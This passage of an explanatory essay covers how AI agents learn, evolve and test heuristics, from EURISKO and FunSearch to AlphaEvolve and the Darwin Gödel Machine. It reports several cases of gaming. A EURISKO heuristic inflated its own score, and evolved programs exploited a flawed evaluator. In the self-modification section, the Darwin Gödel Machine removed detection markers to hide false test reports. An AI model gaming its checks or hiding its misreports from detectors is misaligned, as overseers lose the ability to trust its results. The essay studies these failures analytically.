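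Samanta and colleagues trained the system separately on four kinds of research, with 100 practice runs each. It learned from a quick measure of progress during practice, and a separate evaluation then judged the final results. The number of problems solved out of 100 rose from 50 to 60 for finding formulas that fit data, and from 8 to 10 for finding physical laws. In designing small neural networks, the trained version beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 paired runs. But the number of problems solved fell from 76 to 48 for working out which variables affect which others.

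This fall is the clearest change of the four. If the runs are independent, it is more than four standard errors in size, compared with about 1.4 for the rise from 50 to 60. The system may have learned to raise the quick measure in ways that didn't improve the final result. Any agent that learns from a quick evaluator faces this risk.

One version practised making decisions on the other three kinds of research together, but not on problems about causes. It solved 63 of the formula problems and 84 of the problems about causes, which suggests that some of what it learned was general. Its training in forecasting had included problems about causes, though, so they weren't entirely new to it.

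The researchers had another language model compare 400 pairs of runs, with and without this combined training. With the training, the share of runs that included a test to distinguish between competing ideas rose from 17% to 28%, and the share that kept trying small variations of an unproductive idea fell from 34% to 19%. These are recognisable heuristics for research, though nobody programmed them. They don't always help. In network design, the system was sometimes so ready to make big changes that it abandoned a design it should have refined.

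### What the networks contain

A model's written reasoning shows some of its strategy, but each word comes from a calculation inside the network. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 essay, proposes that these calculations are best understood as many simple rules whose outputs feed into one another.

The essay's most striking evidence comes from arithmetic. Researchers found individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, that respond when, for example, the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180. According to the essay, models with up to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic with partial rules like this one, even though an exact method exists.

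Partial rules can give an exact answer together. Take 226 − 68, and suppose three invented rules each add to the score of every number that fits them:

| Rule | Numbers that fit all the rules so far |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Between 130 and 165 | 158 |

No rule does the subtraction, but 158 gets the highest score. If the last rule were missing, the network might answer 168, which has the right last digit but is ten too high. So a network can get most problems right and still make mistakes that someone who knew the ordinary method wouldn't make.

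The essay also discusses networks trained on board games. OthelloGPT, trained on Othello games, seems to keep track of the board, but it may do so through many separate rules. Another network uses information about future positions, which could mean that it looks ahead in general or that it has memorised common sequences of moves.

The essay acknowledges that one can break down any computation into simple rules if their number is unlimited, so the hypothesis is useful only if people can understand the rules. Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated structures, which biases the evidence toward simple rules. A network that uses partial rules now might learn the general method with more training.

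### Whether training favours internal search

A network could instead learn to search, predicting the results of possible actions and picking the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper, argued that training tends to favour compact procedures. Instructions for searching can be much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation, so training might produce a network that searches.

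*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, replies that a short procedure can take a lot of computation, while a network has a fixed amount for each answer. Its example is a network that runs 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications in each, or 5 billion altogether. If such a network played chess and had 30 possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 810,000 positions, with about 6,200 multiplications for each. The network might choose better moves by spending all 5 billion on recognising what kind of position it is in.

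The essay allows for exceptions. In a maze that changes at random, there are few patterns to learn, so searching may be the best use of the computation. Evolution may also favour search more than gradient descent does, because a genome has little room for detailed rules while a network has billions of parameters.

Critics replied that the argument applies mainly to searches that check many options one by one. The researcher John Wentworth counts any general method of finding good plans as search, including the way people work through subproblems and analogies. Another commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make search efficient. The essay's author answered that such a process does little searching, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as search.

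The argument is also weaker for models that write out their reasoning. A fixed amount of computation per word doesn't limit the total, because the model can keep writing. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and go back, which is a search even if a collection of simple rules produces every word. The evidence fits this combination of simple rules and search better than either alone, although nobody has examined enough of a large model to be sure.

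### When the problems change

Training reduces the work of each later decision because the network has adapted to a particular set of problems. Its shortcuts can fail when the problems change, and which changes do harm depends on the shortcut. Suppose the alien task has weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the attributes vary independently, and luck plays no part. The two heuristics that Binz and colleagues' networks learned would then be right this often:

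| Situation | First attribute only | All four added equally |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 83% | 83% |
| Attributes in random order | 65% | 83% |
| High values of the top attribute become bad | 83%, once feedback shows this | 50% |

The two heuristics do equally well until something changes, so an agent couldn't use their training scores to choose between them. More varied training problems would distinguish them, but would also require more computation and might rule out both.

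The network may give no sign that anything is wrong. If the city closes several bridges, the delivery firm's network will still produce a route in a hundredth of a second. The firm can guard against this by continuing to run the slow search on one route in a thousand and comparing the results. These checks add an average of 0.06 seconds per route, and the firm can use them to decide when to train the network further.

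## Writing and testing new heuristics as programs

The shortcuts in a trained network are hard to study because they exist only as parameter values. If an agent instead writes each candidate heuristic as a short program, it can test the program on practice problems, and people can read it, correct it and use it elsewhere. But it is hard to think of programs worth testing. Levin search tries every possible program, but it takes too long to reach any except the very shortest.

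### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to have heuristics write new heuristics. His first program, AM, used about 250 heuristics to look for interesting mathematical ideas, starting from simple ones about sets. One was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to consider numbers with very few divisors and arrive at the primes. But the heuristics helped less as AM moved further from sets, and AM couldn't change them. In his next program, EURISKO, Lenat stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself.

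EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of a science-fiction war game. Players designed fleets of spaceships within a budget, under long, complicated rules. EURISKO simulated battles between possible fleets overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results in the morning and removed ideas he thought were bad. The resulting fleet won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new fleet designed with EURISKO won again.

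In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament victory and the program about 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The victory is therefore weak evidence that heuristics can improve heuristics without a person choosing among the results.

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, argued that much of the two systems' success came from how they represented ideas. AM wrote mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs. The program for testing whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then their second items, and so on until a list runs out. Deleting the item comparison leaves a program that checks only whether the lists have the same length. This small change gave AM a useful new concept, which led it from sets to numbers.

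Small changes to heuristics rarely worked as well, because a heuristic written as ordinary Lisp code was much longer and a random edit usually broke it. So Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts, such as when to consider it and what to do next. Changing one part then often produced a different heuristic that still made sense. By choosing the parts, Lenat had already done some of the search for good heuristics himself.

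EURISKO also produced a heuristic that exploited its scoring system. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. Lenat found that the new heuristic had quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared.

### From random edits to language models

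Genetic programming is a more general way to evolve programs. It copies the better programs in a population, makes random changes to the copies and swaps parts between them. Researchers who study *hyper-heuristics*, which are methods for generating or choosing heuristics, have often used it to find rules for packing and scheduling. But somebody has to choose the allowed changes for each kind of problem, and most random changes to a program are useless.

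Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, replaced the random changes with suggestions from a language model. The model had learned from a huge amount of human code, so its changes were more likely to make sense. Their system, FunSearch, works like this:

1. **Set up.** A person supplies an evaluator, a simple starting program and usually a skeleton, which is the part of the program that stays fixed.
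2. **Select.** FunSearch picks two programs from its population, favouring those that are short and score well.
3. **Write.** It shows them to the language model in order of score, and the model writes the next version.
4. **Test.** The evaluator runs the new program on a set of problems and combines the scores. It discards programs that take too long or give invalid answers.
5. **Keep.** The program joins the population, and the cycle repeats.

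FunSearch divides the population into separate groups called islands, so that it doesn't end up with many variations of one mediocre idea. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands.

The skeleton makes the search much smaller. In a packing problem, for example, it can contain all the code for reading the items and filling the bins. The language model then only has to write the function that scores each bin for the next item.

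### A rule for packing bins

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the agent must put each one in a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common heuristic, *best fit*, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and searched for a better heuristic.

Suppose items have sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. An item of size 40 arrives, and two open bins have 55 and 90 units of space left. Best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 15, which is too small for any future item. Several of the rules that FunSearch found would avoid this. They use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually choose a bin that will have more space left. Such a rule could choose the second bin and leave a gap of 50, where later items may still fit. If the item had size 54, the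 rule would put it in the first bin and leave a gap of 1.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each heuristic used than a lower bound on the number needed by someone who could see all the items in advance:

| Test problems | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1, a standard set of small problems | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the same kind with more items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, with sizes as in many real scheduling tasks | 3.98% | 0.68% |
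| 100,000 items of the same kind | 3.79% | 0.03% |

If a load needs at least 10,000 bins, an excess of 3.79% means 379 extra bins, and an excess of 0.03% means three. FunSearch developed its rule for the OR tests using only problems the size of those in OR1, but the rule also worked on larger problems.

The comparison favours FunSearch in one way, because FunSearch could adapt its rule to the item sizes in its training problems, while best fit applies the same rule to every load. If some items had a size of 5, a gap of 15 would no longer be wasted, so avoiding it might be a mistake.

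FunSearch also used about a million samples from the language model to get its published results. A person who thought of one new rule every minute, day and night, would need almost two years to produce that many.

### Data centres and planning programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a later system that also combines evolution with programs written by language models. One of its results is a heuristic for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This task resembles bin packing with more than one size per item, since a job needs both memory and processing power. A machine with 20 idle processors and no free memory can't take another job. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the heuristic is meant to reduce this kind of waste.

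According to Google DeepMind (2025), the heuristic had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be like adding 7,000. Outsiders can't check the figure, but it comes from daily use, which makes it better evidence than a score on practice problems.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used it to evolve heuristic search algorithms, which then looked for mathematical objects. This saves computation because one call to a language model can produce a program that tries thousands of possibilities using little computing power.

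Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, applied a simpler method to planning. They described a type of planning task to a language model and asked it several times for a program that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. They tested the programs on practice tasks and kept the best. With the chosen heuristics, a slow Python planner solved many more new tasks than fast C++ planners did with standard heuristics derived by relaxation, and about as many as the strongest method that learns from examples, which also ran in C++. Unlike admissible heuristics, these can overestimate the distance to the goal, so the planner may find a plan that isn't the shortest.

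### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

Corrêa and colleagues sampled programs independently and kept the best, without evolving them. This raises the question of how much evolution adds.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system. One samples programs independently. The other samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sampling in batches on six. On ten tasks of designing heuristics for hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

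ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected some of these results. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that a complicated search is usually necessary.

When researchers compare search methods, they usually let each method generate the same number of new programs. But an evolutionary system includes earlier programs in each prompt, so it uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that each program from evolution took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

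They ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 times each, with 200 rounds per run. They compared the results with up to 8,000 independent samples per task. This table shows how much higher evolution scored, after they removed programs that had cheated:

| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem: spreading points out in a triangle | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
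| Sending data cheaply to several places | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% | 0% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how resources are counted. Their results only partly support this. Counting tokens reduced the average lead from 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task were already within 5% before this change. Removing the cheating programs made a much bigger difference on the transaction task, where the largest apparent lead had been more than 400%.

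Whether a lead of a few percent is small also depends on the task. In circle packing, the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With one of the systems, the best of 40 runs typically scored only 0.8% higher than a single run, so a 4% lead over independent sampling is large for this task.

Evolution's lead over sampling also depends on the model. Most of these runs used GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks when both methods used the same number of tokens, and by over 50% on the task of sending data. A larger budget would probably have increased evolution's lead with GPT-5 mini too, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks.

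*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method between sampling and full evolution. The method keeps only the best program so far, with no population or islands, and asks the model for many edits of it. An edit that scores at least as well replaces the old program.

This method did best on circle packing, with a total radius of 2.63598308, slightly above the best earlier published result and AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. The best run made 14 rounds of 512 edits in under five hours on eight graphics processors. On another problem, about the overlap between a function and its complement, the method also beat AlphaEvolve and repeated sampling, but not the best published result. On the third, about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not clearly differ. Beck and colleagues ran each method only three times per problem. They also used a different language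 model for each problem, so they can't separate the effect of the problem from that of the model.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that sampling is nearly as good on circle packing, partly because how near is near enough depends on the use. Editing the best program so far helps a mathematician who is trying to set a record, where the fifth decimal place matters. But a warehouse manager might accept any packing within 1% of the best, and independent sampling may find one sooner. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, independent sampling reached 2.632, which is within 0.2% of the record.

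### One long search or many short ones

An agent that uses evolution must decide whether to run one search for a long time or start several. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, looked at every combination of up to 40 runs and up to 200 rounds per run. When the task was to schedule work on language models, the best way to use a tenth of the full budget was four runs of 196 rounds each with one system and 36 runs of 22 rounds each with another.

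The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On the data-sending task, a system called EvoX was the worst of three with one run and the best with 40, so a researcher who tried each system once would have rejected it. But finding the best plan this way requires running the whole grid first, which uses the computation that the plan is supposed to save. Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best plan is an open problem.

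### What makes a model good at improving programs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer*, tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including online bin packing. Each model ran twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run. Models that were better at solving a task directly also tended to do better after evolution, but some that started at the same level ended with very different results.

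The best predictor of a model's results was how often it improved on the best solution so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as its initial ability did. Successful models usually made many small improvements to good solutions, while weaker ones jumped between very different ideas, occasionally found something better and then got stuck. The novelty of a model's suggestions didn't predict success, and it helped only when the model was already searching close to good solutions.

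It's not very surprising that runs with more improvements end with better solutions, since the improvements produce those solutions. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which they mixed models to change how well the search refined its solutions. Performance changed as they had predicted. The models were of the same generation as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so newer models may behave differently.

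Models can also improve programs more effectively if they run their own experiments. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a model could write and run up to ten small tests before submitting each program for scoring. For bin packing, it could generate practice loads and see where its rule wasted space, but it never saw the problems used for scoring. With each of three language models, the version with experiments found better heuristics on average than an otherwise identical version without them, both for bin packing and for scheduling jobs in a workshop. It matched the other version's final results with far fewer official evaluations, but whether it was cheaper overall depended on the model and the budget.

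Another option is to train the model while it searches. Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, rewarded a model for programs that entered the population and were likely to be used as a basis for later ones. Their method had the best average result of the six tested on three of four tasks, including bin packing. But its advantage over one of the other training methods could have been due to chance. Beck and colleagues found that their kind of training raised the average score of a model's programs but lowered the best score.

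In the pass@*k* comparisons of reasoning models, training similarly improved results with a single attempt, but the original model did better with many attempts. A search needs only one excellent program, so a higher average quality doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Cheating and lucky scores

The task of scheduling database transactions shows how an evaluator can reward programs that don't do what its designers wanted. A good scheduler orders the transactions so that the database finishes them quickly. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an evolutionary system called OpenEvolve found a scheduler that reduced the total time by 34% compared with an existing method. The scheduler begins with the transactions that write the least data, tries each transaction in every position, and then swaps pairs to see if that helps.

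When Oved and colleagues ran many more searches on this task, one produced a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. The program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each test. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared.

Such programs appeared in only three of the 120 searches that Oved and colleagues checked. But an agent that keeps the best result from many searches is likely to pick such a program. If each search has a 3 in 120 chance of finding the trick, 40 searches have a 64% chance of finding it at least once. Once a search finds the trick, evolution copies it. In one search, the 69 best programs all used it.

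A better evaluator can prevent this. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks checked the finished arrangement directly, and Oved and colleagues found no cheating there. But the designer has to think of the right checks, and a search with a large budget can find mistakes she didn't expect.

A score can also be wrong because of luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. When they retested the winning procedures, the scores fell, because the search had picked procedures with lucky scores. They suggest testing every candidate briefly and then testing the best fifth more thoroughly. They estimate that this takes half as much computation as testing every candidate thoroughly.

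### Programs that rewrite themselves

In the systems so far, people designed the search, and the search only changed the heuristics. A program that can also improve its own search might get better at improving itself. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version of such a program that changes itself only after proving the change is worthwhile.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about its environment. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

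The machine makes a change only if it can prove that making it now is better than continuing to search. It therefore wouldn't make a change that saves a little time but makes a much better change impossible later. Schmidhuber proved that, because of this comparison, any change the machine makes is optimal, given its axioms.

But useful heuristics rarely come with such proofs. To prove that FunSearch's packing rule is worth adopting, a machine would need axioms about which items will arrive, and it would have to derive the expected number of bins from them. Some good changes may have no proof, and a machine with limited computing power could spend all its time looking for one.

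The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, replaces proofs with tests. It is a program that uses a language model to write code, and it can edit its own instructions, tools and working methods, but the language model stays the same. In each round, the system picks a version from its archive of earlier versions, and that version uses records of its failures to write a change to its own code. If the new version still works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

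After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that tries several solutions and chooses between them. The system did worse when the part that wrote the changes stayed fixed, which is the best evidence that improving that part helped. It also did worse when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

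The system couldn't change the human-written rules for picking versions from the archive and testing them. It also relied on the assumption that a version that is better at programming is better at changing itself. This is plausible because changing itself is a programming task, but a better heuristic for packing bins wouldn't make an agent better at evolving heuristics.

The system also cheated in an experiment meant to stop it from reporting tests it hadn't run. The researchers detected these false reports with special markers in its records. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the detector found nothing. A Gödel machine could make a similar mistake if its axioms described its goal badly, since it would then prove that the wrong change was best.

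### What people have to supply

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a fast evaluator can measure partial improvements and a person can isolate the part of the program that needs to change. A packing rule meets these conditions, because a computer can count the bins in seconds and using one bin fewer is a measurable improvement. A method of saving for retirement would not meet any of them unless somebody built a simulator of the saver's life, and the search would then find rules that work in the simulator but might not work for the saver.

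Writing the evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt.

How the problem is described can also matter more than which search method is used. In one of Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Adding hints to the prompt also helps. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert advice, and in one of three without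 it.

The language model supplies human knowledge that a person would otherwise have to provide. It was trained on many programs for sorting, packing and scheduling, so the first programs it writes resemble methods that people have already found useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that it uses much information about the particular problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas. Either way, the search relies on the work of the people who wrote the earlier programs and on the computation that trained the model, neither of which is counted in the search's own computation.

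The remaining cost is considerable. In Oved and colleagues' token comparison, 40 runs of one system on one task used 194 million tokens on average. That would cost about $30 to $120 at the prices Peng and colleagues list for three inexpensive models, which range from 15 to 60 cents per million tokens without discounts for repeated text. Larger models can cost many times more. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by asking for several programs in one call, so that they share a prompt. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has cheap models write most of the programs and calls an expensive one only occasionally. Across 176 tasks, it did at least as well as systems that used an expensive model throughout, and cost up to 80% less.

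The computing needed to search for a new heuristic can be worthwhile for Google, which can use the result on every job that its data centres run. A family packing a car for one holiday would do better to use best fit, an existing heuristic.
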